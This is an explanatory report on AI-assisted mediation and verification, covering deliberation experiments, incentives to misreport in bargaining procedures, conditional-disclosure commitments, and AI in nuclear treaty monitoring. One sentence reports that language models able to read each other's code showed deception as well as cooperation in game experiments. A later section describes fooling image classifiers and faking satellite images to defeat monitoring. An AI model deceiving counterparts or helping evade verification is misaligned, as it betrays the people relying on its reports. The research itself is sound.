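The best-known experiments on AI mediation asked people to agree on a statement, which is easier than agreeing on a bargain. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built a system at Google DeepMind called the Habermas Machine. They tested it on 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, mostly in groups of about five, with questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

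Each person writes an opinion in private. One language model then drafts many group statements, and a second predicts how each person would rank them. The system treats these predictions as votes in an election and picks the winners. The group members then rank the winning drafts themselves and write private criticisms of the one they like best. The system uses these criticisms to produce new drafts. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) attributes the popularity of the statements mainly to the simulated election.

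The 2024 study also compared the system with people. One member of each of 75 groups received some training and a bonus for writing statements the others liked. Group members preferred the machine's statement to the human's 56 per cent of the time. Outside judges found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but no better at including the minority's view. As in the jersey experiment, the human mediators were amateurs.

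The Habermas Machine provides the best evidence that revising a proposal improves it. In three sets of experiments, people preferred the revised statement to the original 64 to 68 per cent of the time. This might have been only because they had put effort into criticising the original, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the system produced some of its drafts without using them. Groups preferred the drafts that used the criticisms. Revision also gave dissenters more influence. People in the minority made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had about that much weight in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones.

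The groups also became less divided. More members ended up on the same side of a question, and the gap between the shares on each side grew by about eight percentage points. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change. However, views also seemed to converge when a human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from this kind of mediation in general.

People gave up nothing by endorsing these statements. Rivals could agree on a carefully worded paragraph about a border and still disagree about where the border should run. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) cites Volpe's related objection that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues' follow-up adds that a system seeking approval from a very large group might produce short, bland statements. It suggests dividing 1,000 people into 100 tables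 of ten, finding common ground at each table, and repeating the process with groups of tables. People could check the statements at each level.

Later work also raises doubts about participation. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation if AI was facilitating it, especially those already sceptical of AI. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops, which limits how much they can take part, however fast the mediator works. It proposes letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf.

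### Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders

*Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes the closest case to a real international conflict. Between April and July 2024, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues worked with the Alliance for Middle East Peace, a network of civil society groups, to find statements that Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders could both support. Israeli Jews, Palestinians from the West Bank and Gaza, and Palestinian citizens of Israel first held separate dialogues, and then about 120 people joined a common one.

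Participants answered questions anonymously and voted on each other's answers. The software searched for answers that had support in every group. One of its measures was the lowest level of agreement in any group, so an answer with 95 per cent support in two groups and 60 per cent in the third would score 60. This stops the largest group from outvoting the others. A language model combined the best answers into clearer statements, with the aim of keeping the participants' own words. Native speakers checked the results, representatives of each side reviewed them, and everyone voted on the final versions without AI involvement.

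The joint dialogue produced five demands to world leaders, each with at least 90 per cent agreement in every group. All three groups ranked an immediate ceasefire and the release of all hostages first. Five further statements, addressed to people in the region, had at least 84 per cent agreement. Konya and colleagues say that many people had doubted that the groups would find meaningful common ground.

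Human reviewers did some of the most delicate work. The Israeli participants had listed "the justification for the attack on October 7th" as something they would not accept from the other side. The reviewers worried that this would prevent anyone from discussing why the attack happened. They agreed that it ruled out calling the attack morally right, but not explaining its causes.

The participants were all peacebuilders, so they were much more likely to agree than the two populations or their governments. They also had nothing to trade, because they were demanding action from other people. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, and it had no comparison group to show what the software added. They report that the United Nations has run more than 60 dialogues on the same platform since 2020, including one during ceasefire negotiations in Libya. A human mediator can use these dialogues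 to learn what many people would accept, but still has to work out the terms.

### What carries over to governments and firms

Only one of the experiments described here, Bergen and Kraus's, compared an AI system with professional mediators, and none involved people negotiating for a government or a firm. The human mediators in the jersey experiment rarely suggested trades, but a trade negotiator or a commercial mediator would know to look for them, so an AI system's lead over amateurs probably overstates what it would add to a professional team.

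On the other hand, these experiments may have been too simple to show where software would help most. A competent person can think through three or four issues, but the 20 provisions in CSIS's Ukraine simulator allow more than a million drafts, even if each provision can only be included or left out. A program can compare all of them, provided it has a reasonable idea of what each party wants. No one has yet tested whether this advantage holds in a real negotiation.

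Finding out what a government wants is harder than asking a seller to divide 100 points. Suppose X is fishing rights and Y is steel tariffs. The exchange that gives each side 70 points leaves B's fishing industry with nothing, and the gains to B's steelmakers don't help it. B's negotiators may therefore have to refuse a deal that is good for the country as a whole, unless their government can compensate the losers. A mediator could include that compensation in its proposal, but only if B's delegation admitted how much trouble the fishing industry could cause at home. An AI mediator could help by interviewing several ministries at once, if they were willing to talk to it. Their answers might conflict, though, and someone in the government would still have to decide which ones counted.

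Calming people down may also matter less in negotiations between delegations. The sellers could walk away out of anger, but a delegation usually works from written instructions and has to answer to superiors if it leaves.

Firms resemble the parties in the experiments more closely than governments do. They can put a price on most of what they want, and a payment can make up for a loss on another issue. Their negotiators answer to boards and shareholders but seldom need the consent of a whole country. A dispute over a supply contract or a patent licence would therefore be a sensible next test, with professional mediators for comparison. Forethought's suggested first pilot, negotiating the temperature of an office, is much less ambitious.

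## Why would the parties tell a mediator the truth?

In the jersey experiment, the researchers showed the mediators what each side wanted. A real mediator has to ask, and a party can sometimes get a better deal by lying. Economists have proved that in some negotiations no procedure can make honesty each party's best strategy without losing some good deals or bringing in money from outside. The proof depends on certain conditions, and most ideas for keeping the parties honest involve changing one of them.

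### How a false report can pay

Adjusted Winner, which the political scientist Steven Brams and the mathematician Alan Taylor developed in the 1990s, reduces the search for trades to arithmetic. Each party privately divides 100 points among the issues, and the mediator then takes two steps:

1. **Assign the issues.** Each issue goes to the party that put more points on it.
2. **Equalise the scores.** If one party is ahead, the mediator moves issues or parts of issues to the other party until their scores match. It starts with the issue where the leader's points are lowest relative to the other party's, because moving that one costs the leader least for each point the other gains.

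If both parties report honestly, the Adjusted Winner procedure gives a division in which neither would prefer the other's share, and no other division would help one without hurting the other. The mediator never has to split more than one issue, according to *The Adjusted Winner Procedure* (Aziz, Brânzei and colleagues, 2015). The paper also reports that people have used the procedure for divorce settlements, and that one study found the agreement between Israel and Egypt under President Carter to be very close to what the procedure would have predicted.

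In the earlier example, A values issues X and Y at 70 and 30, and B values them at 30 and 70. If both are honest, A gets X, B gets Y, and each scores 70. But if A knows what B will report, it can claim to value X at 32 and Y at 68. A still gets X, because 32 is more than 30, and B still gets Y. A now appears to have only 32 points to B's 70, so the mediator moves a share *t* of Y to A to equalise the scores. They match when 32 + 68*t* = 70(1 − *t*), which makes *t* = 38/138, or about 27.5 per cent. A then has 78.3 points by its real priorities, while B has 50.7. The mediator doesn't notice the lie, because both parties have 50.7 points on the reported numbers.

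Other false reports have very different results:

| A claims for X and Y | B claims for X and Y | A's true score | B's true score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 30 (honest) | 30, 70 (honest) | 70 | 70 | 140 |
| 50, 50 | 30, 70 (honest) | 75 | 58.3 | 133.3 |
| 32, 68 | 30, 70 (honest) | 78.3 | 50.7 | 129.0 |
| 28, 72 | 30, 70 (honest) | 21.1 | 50.7 | 71.8 |
| 32, 68 | 68, 32 | 30 | 30 | 60 |

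A's most profitable lie in the table is close to a disastrous one. If A claims 28 for X instead of 32, it loses X and gets part of an issue it cares little about. *Fair division with divisible and indivisible items* (2016) makes the general point that a false report can lower the liar's own gain. In the last row, both parties tell the lie that would have worked against an honest opponent, and each gets the issue it wanted less, which leaves both worse off than if they had split everything in half.

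Aziz and colleagues show that an honest party always gets at least half of the total value by its own count, whatever the other party reports. They also show that, under the usual rule for breaking ties, there may be no pair of reports that neither side would want to change. If one party can choose how to break ties, at least one such pair always exists, and the combined score is at least three-quarters of what honesty would have produced, or 105 points here. But the analysis of these pairs assumes that each party knows the other's true priorities, and rivals usually don't.

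### A limit on every procedure

A better procedure than Adjusted Winner might remove the temptation to lie, but Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that for one basic kind of bargain no procedure can do so and still secure every worthwhile deal. A seller has one object, and a buyer may want it. The theorem has five main conditions:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a range of possibilities for the other, and the two values are independent.
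- The ranges overlap and have no gaps, so nobody can be sure in advance that a sale is worthwhile.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they care only about their average gain in money.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose.
- The seller receives exactly what the buyer pays, with no outside subsidy.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the sale happens if and only if the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

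Suppose the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer. A mediator could remove the incentive to lie by charging the buyer the seller's stated cost, 0.4, and paying the seller the buyer's stated value, 0.6. Neither side's claim would then affect its own price, so a lie could only cause it to miss a good sale or make a bad one. But the mediator would pay out 0.2 more than it collected. Each side has to receive the full gain from the sale, 0.2, to have no reason to lie, and the sale creates only 0.2 in total, so the mediator has to supply the rest.

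To see how much gain is lost, suppose the seller's cost and the buyer's value are each independently and equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1. If every worthwhile sale took place, the average gain would be 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the best possible procedure without a subsidy makes a sale only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's cost by at least 1/4. The probability density of a gap of size *g* is 1 − *g*, so the average gain under this procedure is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) from 1/4 to 1. That is 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the gain if every worthwhile sale took place.

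Chatterjee and Samuelson studied a familiar form of haggling in which a buyer and a seller each name a price at the same time. If the buyer's price is higher, they trade halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller with cost *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. If the cost is 0.4 and the value is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they miss a sale that would have helped both.

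The procedure misses 44 per cent of all worthwhile sales but only 16 per cent of the possible gains, because it loses the sales with the smallest gains. Two simpler arrangements do worse:

| Procedure | When a sale happens | Average total gain | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every worthwhile sale (impossible without subsidy) | *v* is above *c* | 1/6 | 100% |
| Best procedure without subsidy | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/4 | 9/64 | 84% |
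| Fixed price of 1/2 | *c* is below 1/2 and *v* is above it | 1/8 | 75% |
| Broker who maximises its own profit | *v* exceeds *c* by at least 1/2 | 1/12 | 50% |

The broker's profit comes out of the total in the last row. If the company that runs a mediator takes a cut of each deal, and the parties can trade only through that mediator, the company has an incentive to block many deals that would help them.

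### Why a cleverer mediator cannot escape

The theorem covers procedures that nobody has invented yet, including any that an AI might devise. Myerson and Satterthwaite rely on an argument called the revelation principle. Suppose that each party has settled on its best strategy in any given procedure. A mediator could instead ask both parties for their true values, work out what each would have done in the original procedure, and impose the same result. If a party could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have gained by changing its strategy in the original procedure, so that strategy would not have been its best. Every procedure therefore has an honest equivalent with the same results, and proving that no honest procedure is perfect is enough to prove that no procedure is.

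In the honest version of the haggling game, a mediator that receives truthful reports of 0.4 and 0.6 must let the deal fail, even though both sides would gain from a price of 0.5. If the mediator became known for rescuing such deals, the parties would soon start to exaggerate their reports.

A clever mediator can still help by finding terms nobody had thought of, or by learning about the parties from other sources. Public data on shipping costs might show that the seller's cost is at most 0.5 and the buyer's value is at least 0.6. The ranges then no longer overlap, and a price of 0.55 suits both sides whatever the exact figures.

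Some disputes between states also fall outside the theorem. In the earlier war example, both sides would do better with a 60–40 split than with war, whether war would cost B 10 or 30, so a mediator could propose that split without asking about B's costs. A may still hope to get more by making its own demand. The theorem also assumes that each side knows what a deal is worth to it, which may not be true when military strength is secret. If B's army is stronger than A thinks, A overestimates its prospects in a war.

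### Outside money and risk

An outsider could subsidize the deals that would otherwise be missed. In the example with values from 0 to 1, the smallest subsidy that works averages 1/6 per negotiation, equal to the parties' combined average gain. A foreign government might still pay this to prevent a war that would also harm its own citizens. But the parties could then work together to cheat the outsider. If the seller claims a cost of 0 and the buyer claims a value of 1, the buyer pays nothing and the outsider pays the seller 1, which the two parties can then share.

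The theorem also depends on its assumption about risk. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties with private information can reach every worthwhile deal if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth has a large enough effect on what they will pay. They argue that realistic levels of risk aversion can be enough. This makes the theorem a weaker prediction of actual bargaining, although a mediator can't learn from it how cautious a particular government or firm is.

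Competition also helps. An earlier version of *Efficient Bilateral Trade* lists work showing that trade approaches full efficiency as the number of buyers and sellers grows. Firms can often find another supplier or customer, but a state in a border dispute has to deal with the neighbour it has.

### Many deals, or many issues in one deal

If the same parties negotiate many times, a mediator can compare their claims with what it expects. Suppose a supplier and a manufacturer negotiate 100 separate contracts, and the supplier's cost on each is equally likely to be high or low. The mediator could let the supplier claim a high cost only 50 times. If the supplier uses a claim on a low-cost job, it will have one fewer for a high-cost job, where it needs the higher price more. The supplier's best plan is therefore to be nearly honest about its costs.

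With 100 contracts, the true number of expensive jobs will almost always be between 40 and 60, so the limit forces only a few false reports. With two contracts and a limit of one, the true number would differ from the limit half the time. *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading* (Figueroa and Skreta, 2026) describes studies by Jackson and Sonnenschein and by Fang and Norman that use the law of large numbers to get close to full efficiency. But the jobs' costs have to be independent. A rise in energy prices could make all 100 jobs expensive at once, and the limit would then prevent an honest supplier from reporting them all.

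The same idea could apply to many issues in a single treaty, but just adding an issue may not help. Figueroa and Skreta study two parties and two assets, such as patents. The assets are complements if they are worth more together than separately, and substitutes if they are worth less.

| | Assets are complements | Assets are substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| One party owns both | Full efficiency is impossible | Full efficiency can be possible |
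| Each party owns one | Full efficiency can be possible | Full efficiency is impossible |

If two firms each own one of two patents that a product needs, either firm may gain so much from completing the pair that it can pay the other well above the value of a single patent. But if one firm owns both, the patents have to stay together, and the parties are again bargaining over a single object. If one firm owns two substitutes, the result depends partly on the possibility that the second asset is a burden, perhaps because of maintenance fees, so the owner may be glad to sell one. These results assume that the two assets have different values, and they change if the assets are identical.

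A mediator that combines issues therefore needs to know how they affect each other. The values a party places on fishing rights and steel tariffs might add up, but the values it places on controlling a port and the railway leading to it probably would not.

### Proving a claim instead of making it

All of these procedures assume that the parties can make claims but cannot prove them. If they can prove what they say, lying may become impossible, and silence may reveal what they are hiding. Suppose a seller offers a machine whose quality could be anything from 1 to 10, and can show buyers an inspector's report. A seller with a 10 shows the report. Buyers then assume that any silent seller has a 9 at most, so a seller with a 9 shows its report too, and so on down the scale. Economists call this unravelling. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*,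 trace the result to work by Milgrom and Grossman in 1981, and note that it can fail when disclosure is costly or when buyers are unsure whether the seller has any proof to show.

Disclosure can also fail because the other side will use the information. A buyer that proves it would pay 0.8 may face a demand for 0.79. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies such cases, where a counterpart who learns everything about a party would set terms that leave that party no better off than with no deal. The paper finds that, in some equilibria, a party that can prove facts is worse off than if it could not.

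A mediator can reduce this danger by keeping the evidence to itself. If an AI auditor had verified the cost of 0.4 and the value of 0.6, a mediator could propose 0.5 without disclosing either figure. The Myerson–Satterthwaite limit would no longer apply, because the mediator would not depend on what the parties told it. Audits work best for facts that leave records, such as production costs.

### Revealing a secret only on agreed conditions

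DiGiovanni and Clifton, of the Center on Long-Term Risk, consider what rivals could do without a trusted mediator. They adapt a war example from Slantchev and Tarar. State A offers to divide a territory, and state B can accept or fight. A does not know whether B's army is weak or strong, or which of two places is B's weak point. A would lose more by attacking the wrong place than it would gain by attacking the right one, so it won't guess.

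If A thinks B is probably weak, it makes a low offer, and a strong B fights. B could prove its strength and avoid this war by letting A's inspectors see its army, but the inspectors would also find its weak point, so B keeps them out.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each side commit to a rule that depends on the other side's rule. B's rule might be to reveal everything if A's rule commits A to offer a split that reflects B's real strength and never to attack the weak point. If A submits any other rule, B reveals nothing and acts to punish A. A's rule would likewise require B to disclose.

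DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that rules of this kind can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each party at least what it could get if the others tried to punish it without telling it their private information. In earlier work by Forges, parties could lie about their private information, so the outcome also had to give them no reason to lie. DiGiovanni and Clifton can drop that requirement because a party either reveals its true information or reveals nothing.

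Two rules that refer to each other may never reach a decision, because A waits to see what B will do while B waits for A. Tennenholtz's early solution was a computer program that cooperates only with an exact copy of itself, but a trivial difference in the code would prevent cooperation. DiGiovanni and Clifton build on a more flexible design by Oesterheld. Their program usually checks whether the other program would disclose and cooperate, but with a small probability *ε* it discloses and cooperates without checking, which stops the checking from going on forever. A cheat can exploit this slightly, gaining on average at most *u*((1 − *ε*)<sup>−2</sup> − 1), where *u* is the highest possible payoff. With *u* = 100 and *ε* = 0.01, the limit is about 2.

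The result depends on demanding assumptions:

- The parties can prove their private information, or at least choose between proving all of it and none.
- They start with the same beliefs about how likely each possible secret is.
- Their commitments are binding, and each side can inspect the other's.
- They share a source of random numbers that both trust.

DiGiovanni and Clifton say that no existing human institution or AI system has the transparency and ability to commit that this requires. A state would have to show that the program it disclosed controls its behaviour, and the program itself might contain the secret. They suggest letting copies of the AI systems inspect each other inside a sealed box that deletes its contents if a copy tries to leak anything, though the two sides might not both trust the hardware. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) objects that revealing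 source code may be impractical and that different developers' commitments may be incompatible. In early experiments where language models played games and could read each other's code, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner found both cooperation and deception, according to *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025).

The theorem also leaves the parties to choose among many efficient agreements, some of them very unequal. Center on Long-Term Risk points out that the parties may start with different beliefs, so one may think its threat is credible while the other thinks it is a bluff.

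An AI auditor might be a simpler remedy for the war in the example. It could report that B's army is strong without revealing where its weak point is. B would have to trust the auditor with both facts, but neither state would have to expose the program that makes its decisions.

### Making lies rare, small or risky

Forethought argues that even if parties can sometimes benefit from lying, a designer can aim for a system in which lying rarely helps them, gains them little, or helps only in situations they would struggle to recognise.

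The fixed price shows how much of the possible gains the parties might give up to get honest answers. With a price of 1/2, each side only has to say whether it accepts, and neither can gain by lying. Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, point out that the best procedure captures only about 9 percentage points more of the possible gains, and it requires each side to have correct beliefs about the other. They also show that if both sides' values come from the same distribution, a price equal to its average always secures at least half of the possible gains. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, gives the same guarantee when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. Securing only half of the gains is a poor result if the alternative to a deal is war, but a mediator that can estimate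 the range of values well may do much better.

Adjusted Winner illustrates how a mediator can make profitable lies hard to find. A's claim of 32 works only because A knows B's report almost exactly, so the lie becomes dangerous if the mediator keeps the reports secret. Secrecy does less to prevent cautious lies. If A claims to value the issues equally, it gains 5 points at little risk, provided that B really does care more about Y, which A could often learn from a newspaper.

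AI could also help the parties lie. Forethought suggests that a mediator in a high-stakes negotiation might run on transparent code, so the parties can check that it is neutral. One party could then run its own copy against thousands of guesses about the other's report and pick the claim that does best on average. The designers could run the same search before releasing the mediator, and change the procedure if they found a lie that was safe and profitable.

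## Can AI monitor an agreement between rival states?

Once rivals have made a deal, each needs to know whether the other is keeping it. Software already helps monitor one treaty by searching data from sensors around the world for signs of nuclear tests. Tests are relatively easy to monitor because instruments can detect them from far outside the country conducting them. Counting a state's missiles or warheads is harder because it can require access to its military bases.

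### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996. It has never entered into force because some of the 44 states that must ratify it have not done so, but its monitoring network is already working. By the end of 2025, the CTBTO, which runs the network, had certified 293 of the 321 planned stations, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Some stations record waves in the ground, oceans or air, while others collect radioactive particles and gases.

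When the signal at a station rises above the background, software records a detection, with its time, strength and direction. One earthquake can cause detections at dozens of stations at different times, mixed in with detections caused by local noise and other earthquakes. A second program has to work out which detections came from the same event, and where and when each event happened.

Since 2001 a program called Global Association has done this job. It divides the Earth's surface into cells, looks for combinations of detections that could have come from each cell, and uses rules to choose between overlapping candidates. The rules have many settings that are slow and difficult to adjust.

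NET-VISA, a newer program that grew out of a 2009 workshop with machine learning researchers, starts from a statistical model of how events produce detections. The model includes how often events occur in each part of the world, how likely each station is to detect an event of a given size and distance, how large its timing errors usually are, and how often it produces false detections. NET-VISA learns most of these figures from events that human analysts have already reviewed. It then looks for the set of events that best explains the latest detections:

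1. **Propose events.** It treats each detection as the first wave from a possible event and works backwards to a location.
2. **Reassign detections.** It moves detections between the proposed events, or labels them as noise, wherever this makes the whole picture more probable.
3. **Adjust each event.** It tries slightly different places, depths, times and magnitudes.
4. **Drop weak events.** It removes any event that explains the detections no better than noise would.

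Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of an event at a certain place and time are 1 to 10,000 before anyone looks at the data. A real event would produce a matching detection at a given station with probability 0.9, while noise would do so with probability 0.01, so each match multiplies the odds by 90. Three matches raise the odds to about 73 to 1 in favour of a real event. If a fourth station should have detected the event but recorded nothing, that is evidence against it, and the odds fall to about 7 to 1.

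A model that assigns a higher probability to events where earthquakes are common might miss a nuclear test where they are rare. In the example, if events at the site were 100 times rarer, the odds would fall by a factor of 100, but one more matching station would nearly offset this. NET-VISA also assigns some probability to an event everywhere on Earth. When its developers ran it on data from 2013, North Korea's nuclear test that year scored 821.5. The location contributed −12.7 to this score, compared with −4.4 for the most favourable location in the data, so the unusual site made little difference.

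### How much NET-VISA has helped

From July 2018 to July 2019, the network's data centre ran both programs on the same detections and compared each program's list with the final bulletin, which analysts had checked.

| | Global Association | NET-VISA |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the bulletin's events that the program found | 69.8% | 86.4% |
| Share of the program's events that were not in the bulletin | 55.9% | 52.5% |

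NET-VISA missed about 14 per cent of the bulletin's events, compared with 30 per cent for the older program. This 55 per cent reduction is close to the 60 per cent that *Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (2017) gives for earlier tests. The comparison may overstate NET-VISA's advantage, because it learns from the analysts' work and could be copying their habits. However, it also did better than the older program on events that seismologists had independently located to within 5 kilometres.

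The effect on the analysts' own results was smaller. In *Interactive analysis perspective on the implementation of the NET-VISA* (2023), Ali, Qorbani and colleagues report that the analysts' full list of events grew by about 4.6 per cent once they used NET-VISA as well. The analysts search for unexplained signals themselves, so they were probably already finding most of the events that the older program missed.

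Analysts have used NET-VISA as an extra check since January 2018, but in June 2023 the older program still did the standard automatic processing (Ali and colleagues). *Current Status of NET-VISA Toward the Operational use for Nuclear Explosion Monitoring* (Miljanovic Tamarit, Arora and colleagues, 2023), presented that month, reports tests of a version set up to run the whole process. By then, the data centre had spent 14 years developing and testing a program whose errors its analysts could correct.

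### Cameras in nuclear plants and the problem of false alarms

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert uranium or plutonium from civilian plants to weapons. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that states declare what nuclear material they have and where they keep it. IAEA inspectors then measure the material, check the layout of the plants and keep them under surveillance.

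Most of what a camera in a monitored plant records is routine work, so software could save inspectors time by picking out the few images worth checking. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (Vaynman, 2021) suggests using AI to detect and classify objects that move through a camera's field of view. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) reports that the IAEA compares series of satellite radar images to look for undisclosed activity at nuclear sites.

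Even an accurate program will produce mostly false alarms if violations are rare. Suppose a program examines 10,000 observations, five of which show a violation, and it detects 90 per cent of violations and wrongly flags 1 per cent of innocent observations. On average it will flag 4.5 violations and about 100 innocent observations, so only about one alarm in 23 will be real.

Such a program could still be useful. If an inspector needs ten minutes to examine each observation, the roughly 104 alarms would take about 17 hours, while all 10,000 observations would take nearly 1,700 hours. The inspector can dismiss false alarms, for example after seeing that a suspicious container is a cleaning trolley. But an inspector who examines only the alarms won't see the violations that the program missed, and may become careless after dismissing 20 alarms in a row.

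A second sensor can remove most of the false alarms or catch more of the violations, depending on how the inspectors combine the two. This table assumes that both sensors are equally accurate and make their errors independently:

| Rule for raising an alarm | Violations detected, out of 5 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 4.5 | 100 |
| Both sensors must agree | 4.05 | 1 |
| Either sensor is enough | 4.95 | 199 |

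In practice, the same event may trigger a false alarm in both sensors. If half of the false alarms came from maintenance work that triggered both, about 50 would remain even when an alarm required both sensors. Sensors that measure different things are therefore more useful than two similar cameras. In the test-ban network, seismic stations can locate an explosion, and radioactive gas that leaks from the site can show that it was nuclear.

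Nuclear tests are much rarer than the violations in the example. Analysts listed 42,782 events in 2013, and one of them was a nuclear test. A program that wrongly classified 1 per cent of the other events as tests would have produced about 428 false alarms that year.

Somebody also has to decide how many false alarms to accept to avoid missing a violation. When NET-VISA's developers chose how much past data to train it on, they treated a missed event as ten times as bad as a false one. That seems sensible when analysts will check the list of events, but a false alarm does more harm if it leads one government to accuse another of cheating.

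How much uncertainty a government will accept in monitoring an agreement is partly a political choice. Daley (2026) recalls in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a complete nuclear test ban, while the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but neither number came from a technical calculation. The governments disagreed about how much uncertainty to accept, and the treaty they signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

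Better image review also doesn't help inspectors monitor places without cameras. As Baker recounts, the IAEA's earlier system concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect secret ones, and Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections. Governments later gave the IAEA wider powers to investigate suspicious sites. Baker finds no known major failure in the strongest systems that states have used widely to monitor non-proliferation, missile limits and test bans. But those systems faced only a few known attempts at serious cheating, and nobody knows how many attempts went undetected.

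### When better monitoring makes agreement harder

In an article on why arms control is so rare, the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman described what they called the transparency-security trade-off. The information that shows a state is keeping an agreement can also help its rival in a future war. For example, to prove that it has no banned missiles at its bases, a state may have to reveal where the bases are.

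Suppose an agreement to end an arms race would give state B a benefit of 20. State A needs six visits a year to B's bases to be confident that B is not cheating, and each visit reveals secrets, which harms B by 2. The total harm of 12 is less than the benefit, so B can accept. Now suppose A starts to use AI. It can learn more from each visit, so it needs only three, but it also learns more about B's defences, and the harm from each visit rises to 8. The total harm would be 24, which is more than the benefit, so B rejects the agreement even though A's monitoring has improved.

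In the 2021 article, Vaynman proposes three tests for a new monitoring technology.

Monitoring methods differ in whether they need the consent of the state being monitored. A spy satellite photographs the same bases whether or not there is an agreement, so using it to verify a treaty reveals nothing new. On-site inspections need consent, and each one may expose something the state could otherwise have hidden.

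When a state has to give access, the second test is whether it can be sure of what the other side collects. Vaynman calls this demonstrable control. The host state can decide where a human inspector goes and confiscate the inspector's notes, but it cannot stop inspectors from looking around or remembering what they see. A fixed camera gives the host more control because both sides can agree on its direction and resolution.

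The third is whether the technology helps states hide things. If it makes violations easier to conceal, the other side will demand more intrusive inspections. If it only helps a state protect secrets that the agreement does not cover, it can make inspections more acceptable. Vaynman expects most methods of concealment to hide both violations and unrelated secrets.

### Applying the tests to AI

AI does fairly well on Vaynman's first test. Intelligence agencies have more satellite images than people can examine, and software could search them for mobile missiles or new weapons factories. But the image-recognition systems Vaynman describes could be accurate on familiar images and fail in strange ways on unfamiliar ones, which is a serious weakness when the task is to find rare events.

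AI monitoring is hard for rival states to trust, and it can expose their secrets. A government will not want to show a rival the software it also uses for intelligence, and even its own experts may be unable to explain how a neural network reaches a result. The inspected state also can't tell which details are safe to reveal, because AI might combine a harmless-looking measurement with other data to uncover a secret. Technical safeguards, such as confidential computing and inspection devices that hide a warhead's design, are meant to limit what the other side learns.

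AI can also help states cheat. Researchers have fooled image classifiers with small changes to a picture and with stickers on a street sign. Vaynman cites a US defence researcher's warning that an enemy could make a tank look like a delivery truck. A state could fake satellite images too. Experts would probably expose the fakes by comparing them with other images, but the state might gain a few days, which could be enough to hide a short military deployment.

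Vaynman concludes that AI will, on balance, make arms control agreements less likely. This conclusion applies mainly to agreements that rely on inspections or other monitoring that needs the host's cooperation. An important exception is agreements that states can monitor from outside, which she expects AI to make easier.

Daley reaches a similar conclusion five years later. He discusses a possible agreement between the United States and China to declare large AI training runs, but his argument applies to other kinds of monitoring. As analysis improves, the inspected state fears that inspectors will learn too much, so it provides less data. The other side then becomes less certain and asks for more access. Daley adds that a rival can store the data and analyse it later with better systems, so the inspected state has to guess what future AI will be able to find.

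To slow this cycle, Daley proposes that monitoring systems separate evidence of compliance from other information and let the inspected state check what they collected, kept and passed on. He admits that nobody has shown this would work against a determined government. His article extends Vaynman's reasoning but does not test it. Daley and Vaynman are both making forecasts, and neither describes a negotiation that failed because one side wanted to use AI.

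NET-VISA suggests that Vaynman's overall verdict is too broad. It helps run the test-ban network, a shared monitoring system, and governments have accepted it there, at least as an aid to human analysts. As Vaynman points out, member states understand the network's methods well. They can also obtain its data, and NET-VISA's developers planned to give them the code. A seismic wave reveals much less about a country's defences than a visit to a missile base does. NET-VISA therefore passes her second test, which most military AI would fail.

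Vaynman suggests that rivals could get closer to this kind of openness by developing a specialised AI tool together from the start, since neither would trust the other's assurances about a finished product. The test-ban network provides a precedent. Daley notes that a group of scientific experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later became part of it, though he thinks a similar effort for AI would have to move much faster.

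### Counting missiles from space

Vaynman also recommended that arms control rely more on satellites and other tools that do not require access to secret sites. In November 2025, Morić and Korda published a proposal for how this might apply to American and Russian nuclear forces. New START, the last treaty that limited those forces, expired three months later. It allowed each country 700 deployed missiles and bombers and 1,550 deployed warheads. Inspectors had checked these numbers on site, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 and opposed further inspections.

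Morić and Korda propose that the two countries keep New START's limits, resume exchanging data and agree not to interfere with each other's satellites. Each would also make its weapons easier for the other's satellites to observe. They call these steps "cooperative technical means", in contrast to "national technical means", the usual term for a state's own satellites and other intelligence tools.

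| Weapons | What each state would do | What satellites could show | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile silos | Open the silos that the other side chooses, at agreed times | How many silos there are, and perhaps which ones hold missiles | Whether an object in a silo is a decoy |
| Mobile launchers | Mark them with codes and expose them at their bases | How many are at each base | How many are elsewhere |
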